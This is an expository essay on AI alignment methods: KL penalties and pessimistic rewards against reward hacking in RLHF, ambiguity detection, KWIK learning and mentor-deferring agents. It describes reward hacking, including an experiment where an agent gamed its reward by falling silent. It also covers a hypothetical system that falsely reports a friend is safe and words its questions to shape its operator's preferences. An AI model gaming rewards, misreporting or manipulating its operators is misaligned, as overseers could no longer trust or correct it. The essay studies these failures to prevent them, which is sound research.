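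When the only plan that meets all the other requirements includes an unusual step, the system could mark the step and ask a person to check it.

### Penalties for leaving a reference model

Developers already use a rough form of this caution on language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model only approximates what people want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that a reward model may fit the ratings well and still fail once a system optimises for it. This failure, called reward hacking, can produce repetitive or long-winded answers that people dislike.

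The usual remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, typically its own earlier version. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p/p_ref) over the model's outputs. Here p is the probability that the new model gives to an output and p_ref is the probability that the reference model gave it. The best possible policy under this penalty gives each output x a probability proportional to

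p_ref(x) × e^(R(x)/β)

where R(x) is the predicted reward. *GARDO* (2025), a paper about diffusion models, which generate images, uses this formula to show a gap in the protection. If two outputs were equally likely under the reference model, the penalty cancels out and the predicted reward alone decides between them. With β = 1, a mistaken advantage of 3 in predicted reward makes the worse output about 20 times as likely as the better one.

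*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the penalty also restrains useful changes. It proposes steering training towards solutions where small changes to the model hardly affect the predicted reward, on the grounds that the reward model tends to be more accurate there.

A deeper problem arises when the reference model only imitates trustworthy people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) analyses an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff's method and so gives more weight to behaviour with a short description. Take the hypothesis "these people act normally until a certain event, then always do X", which has the same structure as Goodman's "grue" puzzle. If the event has never happened, this fits the data as well as "these people act normally", and it is only slightly longer when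 X and the event are simple. If the extra clause takes 30 bits, the imitator still gives the hypothesis about a billionth of the weight of normal behaviour. Once the event happens, another system can switch permanently to X with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 30 bits. More training data helps extremely slowly, because it rules out only events that have already occurred.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with an agent that played a teacher in a written conversation. The Mixtral language model wrote the student's replies and served as the reference model. The agent earned more reward when the replies sounded more positive, and an empty reply counted as neutral, worth half the maximum. With a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the agent learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. The agent used much of its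 budget on the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little more of the budget.

A budget of 10 nats produced a weaker version of the same behaviour. Another language model compared the transcripts and rated the reference model's teaching better than the agent's 84.7 per cent of the time at 10 nats and 88.7 per cent at 20. With 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference model would do in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers behave this way even that often, so although the agent stayed close to Mixtral's imitation of people, it apparently did not stay close to real people.

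The harm was mild, and Mixtral is not the theorem's ideal imitator. Still, the experiment shows that a preference for simple behaviour can reappear inside a safeguard meant to keep a system close to normal human conduct. Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models gives it. If three models rate an action at 0.5, 0.3 and 0, the imitator uses 0 and no finite budget allows the action. When this leaves the system without a choice, it asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute a workable version, and Cohen and colleagues concede that it could limit superhuman performance.

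A different measure of distance may help sooner. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the chi-squared divergence to compare the situations a system encounters and the actions it takes with those of the reference policy. If a system always does something the reference policy does once in 22,026 times, the KL divergence is 10, but the chi-squared divergence is 22,025. The paper reports that a penalty based on this measure reduced reward hacking better than the usual penalty in four realistic settings, including RLHF.

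### Pessimistic rewards

Developers can also lower the predicted reward wherever it is unreliable. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that an ordinary reward model outputs a single number, with no principled measure of its uncertainty. They replace the number with a distribution of possible rewards r and use the effective reward

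-β log E[e^(-r/β)]

where E is the average over the distribution. Suppose two reward models both give answer A a 5, while they give answer B a 10 and a 2. B has the higher average, 6. With β = 1, however, its effective reward is only 2.7, so the system prefers A. As β grows, the formula approaches the average, and as β shrinks towards zero, it approaches the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues show that several existing rules for combining reward models are special cases or approximations of this formula.

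Pessimism about rewards can sometimes replace the reference penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a model trained on ordinary predicted rewards did much better with this KL penalty, but one trained on pessimistic rewards did better without it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose internal representations are far from those of the fine-tuned model's usual answers, much like a check on absolute similarity. It shows mathematically that this penalty amounts to being pessimistic about rewards in unfamiliar directions.

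*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test. A small language model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. As the number of answers grew, accuracy first rose and then fell, because more of the answers were wrong but scored well. Yu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers to school maths questions. They treated a poor prediction as a sign that an answer was unusual, and lowered its score. The table gives accuracy when the system chose among 512 answers.

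| Questions | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mostly other reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On school maths, the combination also beat 79.3 per cent, the reward model's best result alone with any number of answers. On the other two sets, the system did best when it chose the most typical answer without using the reward model.

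Yu and colleagues give the same reason for their approach as Arbital gives for conservative concepts: developers can collect examples of good answers, but they can't list every way of exploiting a reward model. The choice of features mattered here too. When the second network had to predict the features of a random network instead, accuracy on school maths never rose above 74.9 per cent with 512 answers. Making the second network more accurate didn't help either, because it also predicted unusual answers well, so its errors no longer showed which answers were unusual.

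These questions have correct answers, and some of the improvement may come from format. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer near the top even though it ignored the required layout, and the penalty moved it close to the bottom. In an example with a different question, a short, correct answer followed the layout, and the penalty moved it from near the bottom to the top. More importantly, the second network learned from the language model's typical answers, and nobody had checked that those answers were good. If a model habitually flatters people, a penalty on unusual answers will favour flattery.

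## Detecting ambiguity and asking the user

A conservative learner that has seen 3, 5, 13 and 19 may reject 9, even if the person who chose those numbers would have accepted it. It could avoid this mistake by asking. Ambiguity identification means noticing that the examples fit several plausible concepts and asking a person which one is right. The system has to find cases where those concepts differ and pick the few worth somebody's time.

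### Questions about the wrong boundary

Many learning programs already use active learning, in which they choose cases for people to label, often those they are least sure about. But the answers may only refine a concept the program has already settled on. Yudkowsky imagines this happening with the tank classifier, in the version where all the pictures with tanks were sunny. Brightness is a very simple concept, so the learner probably finds it first. It then shows the user random patterns of pixels at intermediate brightness levels and asks whether they belong with the tank pictures. The baffled user answers "not tanks" every time, so the learner concludes that only very bright pictures count and never asks about a tank on a cloudy day.

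The same thing can happen with numbers. Suppose the learner has decided the concept is the odd numbers from 1 up to some limit, which could be any odd number from 19 to 99. If it always asks about a number near the middle of the remaining range, it can find the limit in at most six questions. But if the person meant the primes from 3 to 19, every answer is "out" and the learner settles on a limit of 19. That limit is correct, but the learner still wrongly accepts 9, which isn't prime.

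MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes a classifier that has seen only house cats and dogs. Its labels don't determine whether a wild cat counts as a cat, and a more precise line between house cats and dogs would not settle the question. Taylor and colleagues point out that in the tank example, a Bayesian classifier could become suitably unsure if it had a variable for how much the light matters, but giving it the right variables is the hard part.

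### Two questions for four concepts

Two questions are enough to identify any of the four candidates in the number example, if the learner asks about 9 first:

| Answer about 9 | Next question | If the answer is "in" | If the answer is "out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In | 21 | All odd numbers | Odd numbers from 3 to 19 |
| Out | 7 | Primes from 3 to 19 | Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 |

Starting with 999 would be worse, because the answer "out" leaves three candidates. In general, k yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^k hypotheses. Twenty answers could therefore be enough for a million hypotheses, if the learner can always find a case that splits the remaining ones about evenly.

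Now suppose the person meant a fifth concept, the odd numbers up to 25. The person says that both 9 and 21 belong, so the learner concludes that the concept is all odd numbers and accepts 999. It can't detect its mistake from the answers, because every possible pair of answers matches one of its four candidates. If the person meant all primes, the learner would settle on the primes from 3 to 19 and wrongly reject 23, which is a much less dangerous mistake.

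The learner could discover that a concept is missing by asking about a case where it thinks it already knows the answer. If it asks about 999 and the person answers "out", that rules out every candidate. Asking about 23 would not have helped, because 23 is in both the set of all odd numbers and the set of odd numbers up to 25.

If the learner asks an open question, such as what the numbers have in common, the person can name a concept that the learner never considered. A language model can ask this and use the reply, whereas an ordinary classifier can only present cases for the person to label. The model could also list plausible readings of the examples and ask which one the person meant. But after training on the examples, its behaviour may follow a reading that it didn't list, so someone would still need to test it on cases where the readings differ. Open questions about values are also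 harder to answer, because people find it much easier to define a set of numbers than a good life.

### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) set out a formal standard for a learner that asks when it is unsure. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses and receives cases one at a time. For each case, it either gives an answer or admits that it doesn't know, and it sees the right label only if it admits this. A single wrong answer counts as failure, and the learner can say that it doesn't know only a limited number of times.

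If the set of hypotheses is finite, a simple method meets this standard:

1. Work out the label that each surviving hypothesis gives to the new case.
2. If the labels are all the same, give that answer.
3. If they differ, ask, and discard every hypothesis that gave the wrong label.

The learner asks only when its hypotheses disagree, so each answer removes at least one. One hypothesis has to remain, so a learner with N hypotheses asks at most N - 1 questions. With the four number concepts, the maximum is three. The learner asks all three if the person meant the primes from 3 to 19 and the cases arrive in the order 999, 9, 7, since each answer then removes only one hypothesis. It can't reduce this to two questions because it doesn't choose the cases.

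Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a bar where one customer starts fights and another prevents them. A fight breaks out whenever the troublemaker is present and the peacemaker is not. With 20 regulars there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs, so the learner needs to ask at most 379 questions to predict every evening correctly. If it memorised the result for each group of customers, it might have to ask about all 1,048,576 groups.

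This guarantee holds even when the cases aren't a random sample, such as when an adversary chooses them or they depend on the learner's own behaviour. It therefore covers cases that an optimiser picks, which the counting argument for short rules does not.

This guarantee holds only if the person's answers are correct and the intended concept is among the hypotheses. If the concept is missing, the limit on the number of questions still applies, but the learner's answers may be wrong, as with the odd numbers up to 25. Taylor and colleagues describe a version that tolerates some missing concepts, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for simple linear hypotheses. They add that efficient methods are known only for simple sets of hypotheses, not for neural networks.

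MIRI explores a weaker assumption, called a grain of truth. Suppose P is the right prior over concepts and Q is the learner's own. The requirement is that

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k

for every concept f and some fixed number k. If k is 100, a concept that deserves a weight of 20 per cent must get at least 0.2 per cent. Early results suggested that a learner could then avoid catastrophic mistakes in some settings. The learner may badly underrate the right concept, but it still can't leave it out.

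Including every possible concept doesn't solve this either. As with the toy blocks, the concepts that fit the labels would disagree about every unlabelled case, so the learner would have to ask about all of them. It still needs an inductive bias to rule some concepts out. Requiring a safe learner never to go beyond its labelled cases would rule out all learning, and people do learn each other's concepts from a few examples.

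### Unanimity as a conservative concept

The cases that all the surviving hypotheses accept form a conservative concept, even without a penalty on volume. Take three short rules that fit the seven labels: "all odd numbers", "all primes" and "odd numbers up to 19". Only the seven primes from 3 to 19 satisfy all three, which is a narrower set than any one of the rules allows. The learner accepts 7, 11 and 17 without asking, rejects 6, and asks about 9, 23 and 999.

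If the person meant any one of the three rules, every number the learner accepts without asking belongs to the intended concept. This is true even if all three rules are wrong, as long as the intended concept includes those seven numbers, as "primes up to 100" does. Adding hypotheses narrows the set of numbers the learner accepts without asking, so it asks more questions. If the list of four examples itself counts as a plausible hypothesis, the learner accepts no other number without asking.

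Asking can become impractical when a good outcome has to meet several conditions at once. Suppose the learner must find out which of n possible conditions matter. Li and colleagues report that a learner that is never allowed to be wrong may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions, or about a million for 40 conditions. A learner that answers "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, or 41 for 40 conditions, and every mistake is the rejection of a good outcome. The second approach seems better for a value learner, provided that someone checks the rejected outcomes and points out the good ones.

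### The relevance problem

A system can also find too many real ambiguities. Soares imagines one that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. It asks whether happy-looking figures need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. The ratings left all three questions open. People find it obvious that brains matter more than elevation, but the system may not.

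The value of a question depends on how likely the answer is to change the system's plans and how much harm the change would prevent. Uncertainty alone is a poor guide, since a learner may be fifty-fifty about the brightness threshold in the tank pictures even though the answer is worthless. Suppose that wrongly ignoring a feature does 1,000 units of harm and asking a question does 1. Asking about a feature is then worth 1,000p - 1, where p is the probability that people care about it. A system that knows nothing about people has to give wind, elevation and brains the same p. If there are 1,000 such features and it asks about 20 a day in random order, it takes 25 days on average to ask about brains.

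Soares suggests that a system with a good model of people might already have the information it needs to rank the questions. A language model has plenty of this information, since people have written a lot about minds and very little about whether breezes matter morally. But if the model is already confident that brains matter, it has little need to ask about them, so the useful questions are about features whose importance to people it is unsure of. If it is wrongly confident that a feature is irrelevant, it will put that question at the bottom of the list, where nobody will answer it. This mistake is most likely with new technology that people haven't yet written about.

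### Training rival hypotheses

A neural network usually learns only one of the hypotheses that fit its examples, which leaves no others to compare it with. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train a network to produce several competing hypotheses. In their running example, every cow is on grass and every camel is on sand, so either the animal or the background predicts every label.

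The network has a shared body and several "heads", each of which makes its own prediction. Every head learns to fit the labelled pictures. Training also uses unlabelled pictures from the setting where people will use the system, and pushes the heads' predictions on those pictures towards statistical independence. Training for maximum disagreement would not work, because two heads that always gave opposite answers would be using the same feature. Suppose the unlabelled pictures contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. The "animal" head's answer then gives 0 bits of information about the "background" head's answer. If two heads always gave the same answer, or always gave opposite answers, one head's answer would give 1 bit of information about the other's.

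A person then labels the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the system keeps the head that does best. For the cows and camels, one picture of a cow in a desert would be enough to choose between the heads.

Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds, with a training set that showed every waterbird on water and every landbird on land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where each system did worst. Their method reached 82.4 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for two networks trained independently. When a person chose between the independent networks, accuracy rose only to 36.0 per cent, probably because both had learned much the same thing. With four labels from the new setting, the method did better than two rival methods did with 128 labels.

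It also worked on the pictures that joined a digit to a car or truck, where ordinary networks had relied entirely on the digit. It got over 75 per cent right when the two halves no longer matched, compared with 50 per cent for chance. A single label was enough to choose the better head, and a person could also choose without a new label by looking at a heat map of which half each head used.

On a standard set of celebrity photographs, however, the method scored 55.0 per cent on the hardest group, while the best rival scored 81.1 per cent. That rival's designers had tuned its settings using labels that identified the groups, and without those labels it scored 40.6 per cent. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports that another method based on disagreement also works when a misleading feature predicts every training label.

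These methods need unlabelled cases on which the rival readings differ. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) measures this by the share of cases on which a wrong rule agrees with the right one. If the person meant the primes from 3 to 19, the rule "odd" agrees on all seven labelled numbers but on only 57 of the numbers from 1 to 100. Any of the other 43 would be a useful number to ask about. If nobody has a picture of a cow in a desert, there is no case on which the heads' predictions differ. For a value learner, the missing cases are outcomes that don't exist yet, so the system would have to generate hypothetical examples. Two heads can also both be wrong, just as the four number concepts can.

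### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong describes a similar proposal in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. In his example, a system gets rewards for pictures of smiling people, which all have the word "happy" written on them. Pictures of people who aren't smiling have the word "sad". The system then learns to change the writing, and can produce a frowning face with "happy" underneath, so the old reward no longer has a single meaning. Armstrong calls this model splintering, and wants the system to respond by producing several candidate rewards, in this case one for the faces and one for the text.

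Concept extrapolation is the task of extending an old concept to a new situation. Sometimes there is one clear way to do this. For example, a car painted a new colour is still a car. But a concept can also extend in more than one way, as when the everyday idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm people feel.

Armstrong's work on pictures also bears on the relevance problem. If every picture shows either two zeros or two ones, one above the other, people see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A program could use hundreds, since each curve of each digit is enough to predict the label. In new pictures with a zero above a one, the two digits differ, but the curves within each digit still occur together. The system then needs to ask only whether the top or the bottom digit matters. This would remove questions about features that always occur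 together, but not those about wind and elevation, which vary independently of happiness.

Armstrong also strongly believes, but says he has not proved, that the intended concept will usually be near the top of the list. If a system learns from videos of happy people, the hypothesis that fits best may be that videos are good in themselves, but real human happiness is still a far more natural reading than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If he is right, a short list of hypotheses could be enough for the unanimity method. *CoinRun* applied his approach to the game where agents ran to the wall instead of the coin, and suggests that the approach could become a full solution to goal misgeneralisation. Success in one game is weak evidence for that, especially since the rival goals in CoinRun are so easy to tell apart.

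### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an ideal agent that hands over control when it is unsure. The agent has many models of how the world works and gives each a weight. It takes the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case value among them. Here is a made-up case:

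| World-model | Weight | Value of new plan | Value of familiar plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With β at 0.85, the agent considers only the first two models and picks the new plan. With β at 0.95, it also considers the third. The new plan could then be worth as little as 0.1, so the agent picks the familiar one.

An agent this cautious would rarely explore, so it has a mentor, who may be a person. At each step, the agent draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability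 of asking falls towards zero.

They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody has described the event in advance. For any event that is simple enough to compute, one of the agent's models matches the real world until the event happens, then predicts zero reward for ever. Experience can't rule this model out before the event, because it fits all the evidence. As long as the agent considers this model, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. Hypotheses with this structure were a weakness for the ideal imitator discussed earlier, but here they act as a safeguard.

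The chance that the agent breaks the precedent is at most

(1 - β)/(c × w)

where w is the true world-model's initial weight and c is the weight of the model that predicts disaster, relative to the true one. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the chance below 1 per cent requires a β of at least 0.9999999. At 0.95 the formula guarantees nothing. The protection also applies to good events, so an agent that will never cause a new kind of disaster may never find the first cure for a disease either, unless its mentor leads the way. And nobody can run the agent except with very simple sets of models.

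### Relying on people's answers

The more questions a person answers, the more likely they are to make at least one mistake. If they answer wrongly 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is 18 per cent over 20 questions and 87 per cent over 200. The strict unanimity method permanently discards the intended concept after a single wrong answer. Li and colleagues have methods for noisy answers, but these need many repetitions. Their formula requires 185 answers to estimate how often people would approve of one kind of case, to within 10 percentage points and with 95 per cent confidence.

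Some cases are too strange for people to judge. Soares describes an operator whose friend needs to go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or abandon them and use the resources it saves to improve the operator's life. If it reports in both cases that the friend is safe, the operator may prefer the second. Asking more often doesn't help when the operator's answers depend on false reports.

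Cohen and Hutter reduce this problem by having the mentor act instead of judging the agent's plans. A person may not see that a complicated sequence of actions will end in disaster, but is unlikely to carry out such a sequence by accident. This is a good reason to ask "What would you do?" rather than "Is this plan all right?", although the answers limit what the system can learn about outcomes that people couldn't bring about themselves.

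The wording of a question can also determine the answer. Someone might say yes to "companions who are always cheerful and never suffer" and no to "machines that imitate happiness and feel nothing", though both describe the same animatronic figures. Soares points out that a system can't avoid influencing its operator, because any question has some effect. If the system scores outcomes by the operator's preferences, it may score higher by asking questions that make those preferences easier to satisfy.

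Asking people to judge the arguments as well doesn't remove this influence. A powerful search for persuasive moral arguments may find an invalid one that convinces nearly everyone, and by the time a person labels it "valid", it has already persuaded them. A more modest check is to give several people the same choice in wordings that favour different answers. If their answers change with the wording, or if informed people disagree as they did about Terri Schiavo, the system should not treat any one reply as the missing label.
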